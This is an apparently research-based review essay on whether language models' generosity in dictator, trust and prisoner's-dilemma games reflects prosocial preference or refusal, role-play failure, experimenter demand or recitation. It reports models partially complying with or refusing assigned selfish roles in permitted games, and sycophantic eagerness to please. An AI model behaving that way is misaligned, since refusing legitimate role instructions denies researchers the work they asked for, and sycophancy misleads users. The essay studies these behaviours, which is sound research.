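# Prosocial preference in language models: telling it apart from refusal, role-play failure and experimenter demand in economic games

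## The claim that models resist selfishness, and its rival explanations

Large language models often share money or cooperate when they play the games that economists use to study generosity. The finding goes back at least to 2023, when Brookins and DeBacker reported that GPT-3.5 was fairer than human participants in one such game. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) lists fifteen comparisons of models with people, dated 2022 to 2026, including theirs. Some researchers take the pattern as a sign of prosocial preference, a stable tendency to give weight to what others receive. Others suspect that it comes from safety training, the wording of the prompt, or the many texts about these games in the models' training data. In this debate, "preference" means a pattern in choices and implies nothing about consciousness.

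The claim looks strongest when a model shares despite an instruction to be selfish. Suppose an experimenter tells a model "you are selfish" and gives it $100 to divide between itself and a stranger, and the model gives away $40. The instruction implies giving nothing, so something else led the model to give the $40. *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, which gave away 22.1% on average when prompted to be a selfish decision-maker.

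### Three games and how people play them

The $100 case is a dictator game, in which one player, the dictator, divides a sum with a recipient who cannot reply, punish or refuse. A dictator who cares only about money keeps all of it. Most people give something, and the average gift is about 28% of the sum, according to a 2011 meta-analysis by Engel that Zhang and colleagues use as their human baseline. The "selfish" model's $40 is more than the average person gives with no instruction. The motive for giving is open to dispute even among people. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) notes that a gift may reflect altruism, a fairness norm or concern for one's self-image.

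In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. With commonly used payoffs, each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Defecting pays more whatever the partner does (5 against 3, or 1 against 0), yet two defectors do worse than two cooperators. A meta-analysis cited in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) found that people cooperate about 37% of the time when they play once.

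The public goods game creates the same conflict with money. In a two-player version from *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* (2026), each player has $100 and decides how much to put in a shared pot, which the experimenter multiplies by 1.3 and splits equally. Each contributed dollar becomes $1.30, but the contributor gets back only 65 cents. Both players end with $130 if they contribute everything and $100 if they contribute nothing. If only one contributes everything, that player ends with $65 and the free-rider with $165. People contribute 37.7% of their money on average, by Affonso's figures, and tend to contribute less in later rounds.

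In a repeated game, a selfish player has good reason to cooperate in one round if that keeps a partner cooperating in the next. The dictator game gives players no such reason, so it is a clearer test of generosity, though a very limited one.

### Training and prompts

A language model begins as a base model, trained only to predict the next piece of text. Developers then train it on example instructions with good responses, and later on pairs of responses that people have ranked, so that it produces more of what people preferred. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) describes this sequence as standard. Safety training, which is part of the later stages, teaches the model to avoid harmful output and decline some requests. It plausibly also makes generous answers more likely. That alone would not show that the generosity is fake, since past experience shapes human preferences too.

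A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that whoever runs an application places before the conversation. A persona prompt tells the model what character, trait or role to adopt, and it can appear in the system prompt or in the user's message. "You are selfish" is a very short persona prompt. It doesn't specify how selfish the model should be, towards whom, or whether a selfish person might still give small amounts, such as a tip.

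### Five explanations of the $40

The preference explanation is that the model values the stranger's money as well as its own. The instruction makes its own share count for more, but the stranger's share still counts, and the two balance at $40. If this is right, the model should stop giving when giving becomes expensive enough.

Under the refusal explanation, the model is resisting the instruction to be selfish. Safety training teaches models to decline requests to behave badly, and "be selfish" may resemble one. An open refusal would produce no number, so the $40 would have to be partial compliance, in which the model accepts the label "selfish" but only partly acts on it. The same model might keep the whole $100 if the prompt gave an innocent reason for keeping it. Some experimental designs also hide refusals. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025) collected answers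 until it had 100 valid ones per scenario, which leaves unusable replies out of the count.

Another possible explanation is role-play failure, which means that the model cannot act consistently as an assigned character, whatever its own tendencies are. It should then be about as bad at playing other characters, including a recklessly generous one. Ma (2024), in *Can Machines Think Like Humans?*, found that assigning models human-like identities did not make them give as humans do in dictator games. But personas can strongly affect behavior. In a multi-agent simulation in *When Identity Overrides Incentives* (2026), over 99% of outcomes for two of Alibaba's Qwen models were a "Green Transition" as long as the agents had personas or could not see the payoffs. When the personas were removed and the payoffs were visible, 88.6% of the larger model's outcomes were a "Tragedy of the Commons". A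 model can evidently follow a role so closely that it neglects the incentives, so a failure to play a selfish character in particular needs its own explanation.

Psychologists have long worried about experimenter demand, in which subjects guess what the experimenter expects or approves of and supply it. A prompt about dividing money with a stranger looks like a test of generosity, so the approved answer is easy to guess. In *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026), people rated gifts that a model made on their behalf, and they scored a gift of zero far below a gift of five units. Models also have a documented tendency to flatter users and adopt their views, called sycophancy, which is a similar weakness. But demand could push a model toward giving either more or less. An experimenter who writes "you are selfish" presumably wants selfish play, so a sycophantic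 model should give less. Demand can explain resistance to selfishness only if the model takes the instruction as a temptation it is supposed to resist, and that assumption needs its own evidence.

Finally, the model may be reciting a memorised answer or, relatedly, misunderstanding the game. The dictator game appears throughout textbooks and journals, and a model can learn that the usual answer is about half without weighing any payoffs. One transcript in *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* opens with the model calling the public goods game a "classic game theory scenario". Recognising a game does not prove recitation, but there are starker cases. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, Bin Tareaf (2026) altered the ultimatum game, in which a second player can reject the offered split, so that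 rejecting an offer earned a guaranteed 40 points. Qwen3-8B still accepted every offer, including offers of 10, which is not plausibly a preference for 10 points over 40.

Several of these explanations can be true at once because they concern different parts of the process. A script might supply a starting answer of $50, and partial compliance with the persona might take off $10. A real but weak preference might account for $15 of the gift and a guess about what the experimenter wants for the rest. The mixture can differ between models. An experiment that rules out recitation, for example by presenting the same game as an unfamiliar story, does not rule out refusal or experimenter demand.

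### How generous models are without instructions

The $40 also has to be compared with what the model gives by default. If that is $50, the word "selfish" reduced giving by $10, but if it is nothing, the word increased giving by $40.

Affonso ran 25 models from seven developers through 38 games, mostly over repeated rounds, and found default cooperation rates from 1.5% to 71.5%. The developer predicted cooperation better than model size or generation did. Rates still changed a lot within a developer's range of models, and in opposite directions.

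| Model | Developer | Cooperation rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini | OpenAI | 50.3% |
| GPT-5 Nano | OpenAI | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | 48.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Google | 8.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Google | 56.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (two versions) | Anthropic | 39–40% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | 71.5% |

These averages measure cooperation rather than giving, and they would change with a different set of opponents. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 92.8% of the time after a partner had cooperated and 4.5% after a partner had defected. The larger models met only scripted opponents, with one trial per condition, while the smaller ones also played each other. The low scores look more reliable, since GPT-5 Nano's cooperation rate stayed below 2.7% in every round. All of these models now have successors, which may behave differently, since results have varied widely between generations.

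The broadest figures for the dictator game are older and come from Li and Shirado's *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025). GPT-4o gave 49.6% on average, while o1, an OpenAI model built to reason at length before answering, gave 42.0%. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash gave 47.3%, and its reasoning version gave 29.7%. DeepSeek-V3 gave 48.8% as dictator but cooperated in 3 of 100 prisoner's dilemmas, which suggests that a single game is weak evidence of a general disposition. None of the twelve freely downloadable models that Bin Tareaf tested in 2026 came within five percentage points of the human average for dictator giving.

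Models' default behaviour can also change quickly. Wu and Xiao (2026), in *Predicting the scale limits of social mechanisms in agent societies*, found that one commercial model's rate of giving rose from roughly 0.6 to 0.93 within days, with no change in the model's name. *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* (2026) compares two OpenAI models in a game where players take turns to grab a pot of money or pass it on. GPT-5.1 was markedly cooperative, but GPT-5.4, released less than six months later, always grabbed from the third decision onwards. The paper suggests that OpenAI may have corrected for sycophancy. If that conjecture is right, some of the earlier cooperation was eagerness to please.

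### Who believes it, and what "preference" would have to mean

Affonso leans towards the preference reading. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 57% of the time in the last round of a ten-round game, when there were no future partners to impress. He suggests that such models may treat cooperation as a "terminal value", something pursued for its own sake, but concedes that they may just fail to apply the reasoning that favours defecting in the last round. *The Emergence of Altruism in Large-Language-Model Agents Society* (2025) goes further. It sorts models into "Adaptive Egoists" and "Altruistic Optimizers" and attributes an "inherent altruistic logic" to the second group. *Utility Engineering* (2025) gives a more general argument for treating models' choices as evidence of preferences. It fits utilities, numerical scores for how much a model favours each outcome, and finds that more capable models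 more often choose the outcome with the highest score.

The doubters include Ma, who found that giving varied with the model and the prompt in no clear pattern, and Bin Tareaf, who saw one model's cooperation fall by 58 percentage points when he changed only the order of the two options. Zhang and colleagues take a middle position. They found that altering certain internal features changed giving, but they insist that generous output by itself does not show what produced it.

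Part of this quarrel is about the word. A usable definition has to say what a preference predicts. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, take theirs from the economics of revealed preference, which infers what choosers favour from what they pick. They studied financial risk and not giving, but their tests carry over. Choices should not run in circles (A over B, B over C, C over A), and the value of an option should not depend on its place in the list. They also require "completeness", which they measure as the total probability that a model assigns to the answers on the menu:

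C = P(answer 1) + P(answer 2) + … , summed over the allowed answers only.

If a model choosing between options A and B puts 70% of its probability on those two and 30% on other text, then C, the total probability on the offered options, is 0.7. An answer other than A or B does not show which of the two the model prefers. A refusal in the dictator game is therefore missing data about preference and should not be counted as generous or selfish.

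Stable answers alone don't show that a model has a genuine preference. Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, rewrote a simple gamble in dozens of ways that shouldn't affect a genuine preference, such as adding that a financial adviser would review the answer. Most of the newest models hardly changed their answers. The paper's explanation is that these models increasingly just calculate the average payoff, which is the same however the question is worded. A model with the rule "always split evenly" would look equally stable without considering what it gives up by splitting.

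So the definition also needs sensitivity. Let *w* be the weight a model gives to a stranger's dollar, relative to 1 for its own, and let *m* be the number of dollars the stranger receives for each dollar the model gives up. In the simplest version, giving is worthwhile when *w* × *m* is greater than 1. A model with *w* = 0.5 gives when *m* is greater than 2 and keeps its money when *m* is less. This version implies giving everything or nothing, so a gift of $40 out of $100 needs something extra to explain it, such as a taste for equal shares or a declining value for each further dollar. A genuine prosocial preference is therefore a pattern of choice that changes with the costs and benefits of giving but stays the same when only the wording changes. It comes in degrees, and it would be unfair to require perfect steadiness, since people show framing effects too and Buchanan and Foster found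 that models ranked options consistently while the strength of the ranking shifted with presentation.

### Money that nobody receives

Even with a good definition, a model's generosity in a dictator game is hard to interpret. Economists normally pay human subjects the money they keep, so a generous subject leaves with less. A model keeps no money. If the $100 is worth nothing to it, it loses nothing by giving away $40, and even a slight tendency towards fairness, or towards a familiar answer, is enough to produce the gift.

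It is also unclear what "selfish" refers to. It might mean keeping money for the character in the story, or for the user on whose behalf the model is playing, in which case keeping all $100 looks more like loyal service than greed. It might also refer to the model itself, though *Justice After Identity* (2026) argues that models may appear impartial because they have no lasting stakes. The paper distinguishes between writing as though one had interests, protecting oneself in order to complete an assigned goal, and actually caring about one's own existence. Behavioural experiments can study the first two but cannot establish the third.

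Mikaelson and colleagues offer the best evidence that stated payoffs have some effect on models' choices anyway. They had nine models choose between sure and risky amounts of tokens for themselves, a human or another AI. When the tokens had no stated use, five of the nine already chose differently depending on the recipient. Claude Opus 5 treated a gamble worth 10 tokens on average as equal to a sure 9.10 when it played for itself and a sure 7.98 when it played for a human. The researchers then told the models that tokens would bring extra computing power, stronger steering towards helpful behaviour or, for a human recipient, dollars. Eight of the nine changed their choices in at least one condition, nearly always towards caution. Only GPT-5.6 did not.

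These choices were about risk rather than sharing, and the reactions do not show that any model expected to receive the computing power. They do show that only some models treat "for me" and "for a person" as different instructions. If a model treats them as the same, its choice between giving $40 and keeping it may be only a choice between two ways to complete the text.

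## Experiments that tell a model to be selfish

The most direct way to test whether a model resists selfishness is to give it a selfish character in an economic game and measure how much money it keeps. A model that resists should keep less than the role implies. It should also follow a selfish role less closely than a generous one; otherwise, it may just be weak at role-play. Researchers have run versions of this test since 2023, and in most of the economic games, models given selfish roles acted quite selfishly. The best evidence that models struggle with selfish roles comes from fiction writing rather than from these games.

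### GPT-3.5 as a selfish dictator

Phelps and Russell (2024), in *The Machine Psychology of Cooperation*, tested three 2023 versions of GPT-3.5. They wrote three role prompts for each of five groups. One prompt in the selfish group described the player as "a cunning strategist who prioritizes your own well-being", one in the competitive group as "a ruthless equities trader", and one in the altruistic group as "a selfless philanthropist". The control prompts were either a neutral line, such as "You are a helpful assistant", or blank. The researchers also varied details that shouldn't matter, such as capital letters and the order of the options. Each player made one choice in the dictator game and played six rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against a scripted partner.

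| Role | Share given in the dictator game | Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Altruistic | 44% | 67% |
| Cooperative | 38% | 62% |
| Control | 18% | 56% |
| Selfish | 5% | 41% |
| Competitive | 3% | 34% |

The median selfish dictator gave nothing. Hidden refusals probably don't explain this, since the selfish group lost fewer answers to refusals and invalid choices than the control group did. The altruists strayed further from their role, typically giving half when a selfless philanthropist might be expected to give most of the money. Most players gave either nothing or exactly half, so the averages mainly show how many players chose each.

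The selfish players' 41% cooperation rate could reflect self-interest as well as resistance to the instruction. Two of the four scripted partners played tit-for-tat, copying the player's previous move. In each round, both sides earned $5 if they cooperated and $3 if they defected, while a lone defector earned $7 and a lone cooperator nothing. Against a tit-for-tat partner that opens by cooperating, a player who always defects earns $22 over six rounds, $7 in the first and $3 in each of the other five. A player who cooperates for five rounds and defects in the last earns $32. So even a selfish player has reason to cooperate until it learns what kind of partner it has, and in two of the three GPT-3.5 versions the selfish players did cooperate less with partners who opened by defecting. Phelps and Russell analysed the share of cooperative moves per game, which doesn't show whether selfish players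 saved a defection for the last round.

These models are now outdated, but the result shows that an early chat model, already trained on human feedback, would play a selfish dictator almost perfectly. The Llama model that gave 22.1% under a selfish prompt in Zhang and colleagues' study came later, so whatever kept it from giving less was not common to all models trained on human feedback.

### A selfish player who sends money

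In the trust game, a sender passes money to a receiver, the experimenter triples it, and the receiver chooses how much to return. Ou, Eikmans and colleagues (2025), in *Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning*, had ChatGPT-4, Claude and Bard (Google's chatbot, now called Gemini) play it between November 2023 and January 2024. Both players started with 12 points, and the sender could pass on 0, 4, 8 or 12. When told to be selfish, Claude as sender passed on 20% of its points in a one-round game and 66% in the first round of a six-round game.

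Sending points could reflect weak role-play or good selfish strategy. A sender who passes on all 12 points leaves the receiver with 48, and profits if the receiver returns more than a quarter of them. This is more likely in a longer game, where a receiver who returns nothing can expect to receive nothing in the next round. A shrewd, selfish player might well send 20% in a single-round game and 66% in the first round of a six-round game.

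Two other results count against the strategic reading. In a third version of the game, the players rolled a die after each round and stopped if it showed a six. This game lasts about four rounds on average, long enough to make building trust worthwhile, yet selfish Claude sent only 18%. As a selfish receiver, Claude also returned nothing in the first of six rounds, when returning a little would have encouraged the sender to continue. Claude played both roles, so its selfish sender was investing in a partner that gave nothing back. Inconsistency explains the 66% better than strategy or kindness does. ChatGPT-4 was more consistent. Its selfish sender passed on 23% in the single round and 35% in the repeated game, and its selfish receiver returned 7% and 19%.

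Sending points is a poor measure of selfishness. The human participants, all women, had also played a dictator game, and Ou and colleagues classed those who gave away less than a tenth of their money in it as selfish. These selfish participants still sent about half their points in the one-round trust game. The amount the receiver returns in that game is a better measure, because returning points can't bring any later gain and the receiver is effectively a dictator. The selfish participants returned 18% as receivers. When playing a selfish character, Bard returned 17%, ChatGPT-4 7% and Claude nothing, so by this measure none of the three chatbots was less selfish than the selfish participants.

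### Selfishness by degrees

In *When artificial minds negotiate*, Ferraz, Olah and colleagues (2026) used five levels of selfishness rather than a single word like "selfish". The levels were based on what psychologists call the Dark Factor of Personality, a general tendency to pursue one's own interests at other people's expense. The level 1 prompt told the model that it would "rarely act in ways that harm others". The level 5 prompt told it that it would "ruthlessly pursue" its own interests and was willing to inflict harm. Seventeen freely downloadable models then played an ultimatum game over €40. Proposers chose between an equal split and keeping €32, and responders decided whether to accept €8 or reject it and leave both sides with nothing.

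Proposers followed the prompt closely. They offered the equal split 91% of the time at level 1, 77% at level 2, 42% at level 3 and 17% at level 5. The remaining equal offers at level 5 do not necessarily show resistance to the prompt, since an equal offer protects a selfish proposer against rejection. The effect had the same direction in all 17 models, but its size varied greatly. One small DeepSeek model offered the equal split 94% of the time across all levels.

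Responders looked much less obedient. They accepted the €8 in 69% of cases at level 1, 92% at level 3 and 75% at level 5. Ferraz and colleagues suggest that the late fall may reflect safety training that resists the most selfish framings. There is a simpler possibility. A responder who wants only money should take the €8, but the level 5 character is also willing to hurt people, and for a price of €8 it can cost the proposer €32. Greed and malice recommend opposite moves here, so neither move is clearly out of character. (The paper describes the human pattern for responders in both directions, as more acceptance in one place and less in another, so the comparison with people doesn't help.)

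In a further test with five of the models, the researchers spelled out what each level implied for the player's payoffs, and the correlation between selfishness and acceptance rose from −0.29 to +0.46. Some of the responders' apparent stubbornness therefore arose because they failed to work out which move the character would make. In a smaller check, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.1, two OpenAI models released in 2025, showed even more all-or-nothing behaviour than the open models.

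### Acting a selfish character

The strongest evidence that models have special trouble with selfish roles comes from *Too Good to be Bad* (Yi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025). Its benchmark, Moral RolePlay, uses scenes from fiction and has 800 characters, 200 at each of four moral levels. Level 1 is for moral paragons such as Jean Valjean in *Les Misérables*, and level 2 is for flawed but good people. Level 3 is for egoists, who put their own interests first without necessarily wishing anyone harm. Level 4 is for villains such as Joffrey Baratheon, the cruel boy king. The prompt tells the model that it is an expert actor, describes the character and the scene, and asks it to continue the story in the character's voice.

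Another language model then marks the performance. It lists each place where the character's words, actions or thoughts don't fit the description and rates each fault from 1 (minor) to 5 (severe). The score is

S = 5 − 0.5 × D − 0.1 × D_m + 0.15 × T

where D is the sum of the fault ratings, D_m is the rating of the worst single fault, and T is the number of turns in which the character speaks. The last term compensates long performances for having more chances to go wrong. A character who speaks six times and commits two faults, rated 2 and 3, scores 5 − 2.5 − 0.3 + 0.9 = 3.1.

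Across the models tested, the average score was 3.21 for paragons, 3.14 for flawed but good characters, 2.71 for egoists and 2.62 for villains. Most of the decline, 0.43, comes between flawed but good characters (level 2) and egoists (level 3), compared with 0.07 and 0.09 at the other two steps. This suggests that self-interest is enough to lower the score, since an objection mainly to cruelty should produce the largest drop between egoists and villains. The drop from level 2 to level 3 ranged from 0.24 for a version of DeepSeek-V3.1 to 0.65 for Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, and was 0.48 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. It persisted when the prompt said "you are playing" instead of "you are", and letting the models reason first didn't help.

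Yi and colleagues argue that safety training makes deceitful and selfish characters hard for models to write because it teaches them to be honest and helpful. They point out that Claude models do worse as villains than their general quality would predict. This is consistent with their explanation, but the two lowest villain scores belong to Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek-V3. The results for individual traits are less consistent with it. Egoists described as selfish drew an average penalty of 3.44, and paragons described as loyal drew 3.43, even though developers don't train models to avoid loyalty. Among villains, "loyal" and "ambitious" characters drew penalties about as large as those for "selfish" ones, or larger, and "cruel" characters drew smaller ones.

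The 0.43-point drop is also smaller than the effect of one extra minor fault per character, which lowers the score by at least 0.5 points. Speaking three fewer times would lower it by 0.45, so if models wrote shorter parts for egoists, scores would fall even if the acting were just as good.

Scores from a model can show that the same models play one set of characters worse than another under a fixed procedure. This counts against a general inability to role-play but doesn't explain the difference. The scorer is also a trained language model, and its scores may reflect fixed assumptions about how an egoist behaves. Characters at the four levels also differ in more than morality. An egoist who manipulates people has to say one thing while wanting another, which is harder to write than plain courage. A fairer comparison would set egoists beside good characters who deceive, such as undercover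 agents.

Most importantly, a model can play a villain badly without being prosocial. In the paper's main example, Claude Opus 4.1 had to write a meeting between two scheming tyrants, and it had them insult, threaten and shove each other. The marker rightly objected that the characters had lost their cunning, but they were hardly prosocial. A model could fail the benchmark this way and still keep all $100 in a dictator game. The study's models date from 2025 and have been superseded, so the scores are also a poor guide to how well current models can act.

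### Personas that have nothing to do with selfishness

Some persona experiments seem to show resistance because the persona hardly changes anything. For *What Do LLMs Want?* (2026), a US Federal Reserve working paper, Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues gave seven open models 60 invented American personas and collected about 25,000 dictator-game responses from each model. The persona accounted for between 0.9% and 5.6% of the variation in gifts for six of the models, and 64.8% for Google's Gemma 3.

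The six low figures show that age, job and home town barely affect how much these models give. They don't show that the models would stay fair in any role, or how they would respond to "you are selfish", because the personas were demographic. One was Kayla, a 54-year-old secretary from Dallas, Georgia, with Southern charm and an occasional competitive streak. That description doesn't specify how much of $510 she would give away, so a model that gives the same amount as Kayla and as a librarian hasn't disobeyed an instruction, and may even be portraying both accurately.

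Gemma 3, by contrast, gave nothing without a persona, and its explanations cited rational self-interest. With a persona it usually gave something, though often less than the other models. Because an ordinary human identity made it more generous, "no persona" and "neutral persona" are not interchangeable baselines. Cook and colleagues found stronger ways to change giving in the other models, including disguising the game as a currency trade and altering the models' internal states.

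The personas did change how models explained their offers. When Mistral Small 3.1 played Kathleen, an accountant, its offer was little changed at 45%, but it now justified the split as a practical balance in keeping with her professional values.

### Trait, goal and client

These experiments use at least three kinds of instruction, which people often treat as one. "You are selfish" assigns the model a trait, "Earn as much money as you can" sets a goal, and "Advise this player" or "play on behalf of this user" gives it a client. All three seem to call for keeping the $100, but they put different pressures on the model.

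Telling a model that it is selfish is vague and may sound like a request to behave badly. Telling it to win as much money as possible is precise and morally neutral, since people commonly try to do that in games. If it is told to act for a client, keeping the money becomes a way to help someone else. If a model gives away $40 when told it is selfish but nothing under the other two instructions, the word "selfish" is probably causing it to give. If it gives $40 in all three cases, a preference for sharing becomes more plausible, although a memorised habit of splitting money would produce the same result.

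Phelps and Russell combined the first two, the goal and the trait. Their dictator instructions told every player, including the altruists, that "The object is to earn money for yourself", and also told players to stay consistent with their roles. The selfish players were therefore told twice to be selfish, while the altruists got contradictory instructions. The control group happens to test the goal alone, and it gave 18% on average. Adding a selfish trait lowered that to 5% and adding an altruistic one raised it to 44%, so the trait could override the goal, at least in GPT-3.5.

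The baseline runs in Cook and colleagues come close to testing the client instruction. Cook and colleagues assigned no trait in these runs and asked models to advise "Player A", to play as Player A, or to play directly in the first person. The table gives the estimated share that each model offered or recommended offering.

| Model | Advising Player A | Playing as Player A | Playing in the first person |
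|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | 1% | 45% | 46% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 1% | 44% | 16% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 6% | 51% | 29% |
| Phi-4 | 52% | 45% | 54% |
| Gemma 3 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The first three models can clearly identify the selfish choice, because they recommend keeping the money when they advise a client, but they don't keep it when they play themselves. One explanation is that they have a prosocial preference and set it aside when their job is to advise. Another is that a request for advice prompts the textbook solution, while a request to play a person prompts what people usually do, which is to share. In the paper's printed example of the first-person version, the recipient is also "me", the user who is typing, so a model trained to please its user might be generous only to that person.

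*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest evidence for newer models. Its premise is that users give assistants a broad direction and leave the details to them. The researchers asked Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini to write strategies for three group games, including a public goods game. Half of the 9,216 strategies were meant to be selfish and half collective. Each model described a strategy in words and then turned it into code, so it could not soften a selfish strategy during play.

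The models seem to have written selfish strategies when told to. Willis and colleagues simulated a population of 512 users who tended to copy whoever was earning more. When the users played in large groups, selfish strategies took over and total earnings fell, which would be unlikely if the models had written generous strategies under a selfish label. The selfish and collective strategies were least distinct for Gemini in all three games, but that figure alone doesn't show whether its selfish strategies were too generous or its collective ones too selfish.

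### What a fair test would hold constant

A selfish persona needs an altruistic one of the same strength beside it. "You care only about your own payoff" pairs with "you care only about the other player's payoff", and the second should produce a gift of the whole $100. The useful comparison is how far each persona moves the model from its default towards the extreme that the persona implies. If *g* is the default gift as a percentage, *s* the gift under the selfish persona and *a* the gift under the altruistic one, then

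selfish movement = (*g* − *s*) / *g*

altruistic movement = (*a* − *g*) / (100 − *g*)

If a model resisted selfishness, the first number would be smaller than the second. GPT-3.5 showed the reverse. Taking the control group's 18% as the default, the selfish roles moved it 72% of the way to giving nothing, while the altruistic roles moved it 32% of the way to giving everything. However, the instruction to earn money for oneself favored the selfish roles. The one-round trust game is less one-sided. Claude normally sent roughly half, but sent 20% in the selfish role and 87% in the unselfish one, so it moved somewhat further in the generous direction. Bard hardly moved in the selfish role, sending 49%, and sent 66% in the unselfish one. Sending is partly a gamble, so these two comparisons are only suggestive.

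To test whether a model is simply bad at playing unusual characters, the experiment needs personas that are as far from the model's normal behaviour as the selfish one but have no moral content. Matched altruists are not enough, because altruism has moral content. A suitable persona is a player obsessed with the number seven, who should give $7 or $77. If the model gives $50 as this character and $40 as the selfish one, it is bad at playing characters in general. If it plays the seven-obsessed character perfectly but still gives $40 as the selfish one, its difficulty is specific to selfishness.

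The experimenter also has to check that the model can identify the selfish move, even in a game as simple as the dictator game. In the version used by Cook and colleagues, the recipient could reject the offer, but the dictator then kept everything, so rejection did the dictator no harm. The explanation Microsoft's Phi-4 gave for offering 40% was that people commonly accept such offers, which is a good reason in an ultimatum game but irrelevant here. Asking the model which division would leave the player with the most money would catch this mistake. It is safer to ask in a separate conversation, because the question also hints at the selfish move.

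The last control is to word the persona so that it doesn't state the outcome the experiment measures. Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, ran into this problem with PsyAgentBench, a set of classic psychology experiments adapted for language models. In the reciprocity task, another player does the model an unrequested favour, or doesn't, and then asks for something costly. People tend to feel indebted after a favour, and the task is meant to test whether models behave the same way. When Bose added a one-sentence personality description, a model described as "warm, cooperative, and values group harmony highly" agreed to the request 100% of the time, and one described as "skeptical, independent-minded, and comfortable disagreeing with others" agreed about 0% of the time, with or without the favour. Without a persona, the favour raised compliance in one version of the task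 and lowered it in another.

The persona dominated the experiment's results. Telling a model that it is cooperative and then asking it to cooperate nearly gives it the answer, so Bose treats the result as a response to an instruction and makes no claim about personality. The result comes from a single model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, but the problem is general. Telling a model "You are selfish" in a dictator game has the same flaw, because a model that keeps everything may only be following orders, and its obedience tells us little about what it would otherwise favour. A better persona would describe selfishness in other situations, for instance as someone who never lends tools and always takes the last slice, and leave the model to work out what such a person does with $100. However, an indirect description is a weaker instruction, so if the model gives away $40, it is harder to say that it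 disobeyed.

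## Refusals and half-compliance in the data

The average gift in a dictator game includes only the replies that give a usable amount. When a model declines to play or answers in a form the software can't read, researchers commonly drop the reply and ask again. Two averages may then differ because the model gave different amounts, or only because different replies were dropped.

*When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* reviewed twelve published experiments and found that only four reported how many replies were invalid. It counts refusals as invalid, along with answers that are in the wrong format or break the rules of the task, such as dividing 100 points into shares that don't add up to 100. In its own budget tasks, three of the four models never produced an invalid reply, and Llama did so in only one simulation. Those tasks were abstract, though, and telling a model to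 be selfish is more likely to cause a refusal.

### Four ways to avoid being selfish

Open refusals are the easiest to spot. The review quotes a reply in which a model objected that "I am not capable of making decisions on my own". Sometimes a model lectures the user about fairness and then divides the money anyway. A program that searches for apologies would discard this gift, while one that searches for numbers would keep it but miss the objection. An unusable answer, with no amount or an impossible one, could be a disguised refusal or a formatting error. Partial compliance, or a token gesture, is harder to catch because nothing in the reply looks unusual, so the $40 counts as generosity in the average. One example may be Claude playing a selfish sender in Ou and colleagues' repeated game, where it passed on 66% of its points.

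The answer format limits how a model can refuse or half-comply. Zhang and colleagues told Llama to output only a whole number. This makes the data tidy, but a model that objects to the role can show it only by breaking the format or choosing a different number. Llama gave away 22.1% as a selfish player, and some of that could reflect reluctance to play the role.

Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2025), in *Benevolent Dictators?*, had eight models answer a dictator game in free text. Each model then converted its own reply into two amounts or labelled it a refusal, and the researchers removed the refusals and malformed answers. Most of the models tended towards an even split. Free-text answers keep objections visible, but because each model labelled its own refusals, a difference between two models could come from how they played or how they labelled their replies.

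### A coding scheme

Existing codebooks disagree about how to label replies that both refuse and answer. *WildGuard* (2024), a set of moderation tools, counts a reply that refuses and then answers as compliance, whereas *ALTSTEER* (2026) counts it as a partial refusal. *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (2026) gives each reply one main label and separately flags any that contain both a refusal and a real attempt. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) grades how much of the request a reply fulfils, so a complete answer with warnings gets full credit and a lecture alone gets none.

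*You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has the most useful codebook for games. Coders judge each reply by what it delivers, because models sometimes announce a refusal and then do the task. They also record the stated reason for each refusal, which may be inability, the developer's policy, ethics or none. Two people coded 100 replies and agreed on every action and reason. GPT-5.5 matched their labels for 95% of actions and 94% of reasons, which is good enough for large datasets if someone checks a sample.

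For a $100 dictator game, these ideas combine into the following scheme.

| Role in the prompt | Reply | Code | Gift to record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | Declines and names no amount | Open refusal, with stated reason | None |
| Selfish | Objects to selfishness, then gives $40 | Choice with objection | $40 |
| Selfish | Gives shares that add up to $120 | Unusable answer | None |
| Selfish | Accepts the role, then gives $40 | Partial compliance | $40 |
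| Selfish | Keeps all $100 | Full compliance | $0 |
| None | Gives $40 | Completed generous choice | $40 |

The same $40 appears under three codes, and most datasets would store all three as the number 40. "Partial compliance" describes the reply without explaining it. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) classes partial compliance as a kind of refusal, which makes sense for its material, where a model answers a risky question with vague generalities. That classification would be premature in an economic game, because the $40 might also come from poor role-play or a real preference for sharing. No coding scheme can identify the cause from the selfish condition alone, because any gift there falls short of the instruction. A gift can be coded as a completed generous choice only in conditions that don't ask for selfishness.

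### A task where refusal was the main result

Bose found by accident how much unusable answers can matter. One task in PsyAgentBench adapts the minimal-group experiment, in which psychologists group people by something trivial, such as whether they prefer Klee's or Kandinsky's paintings, and ask them to divide points between the groups. People tend to favour their own group. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B often declined to divide the points.

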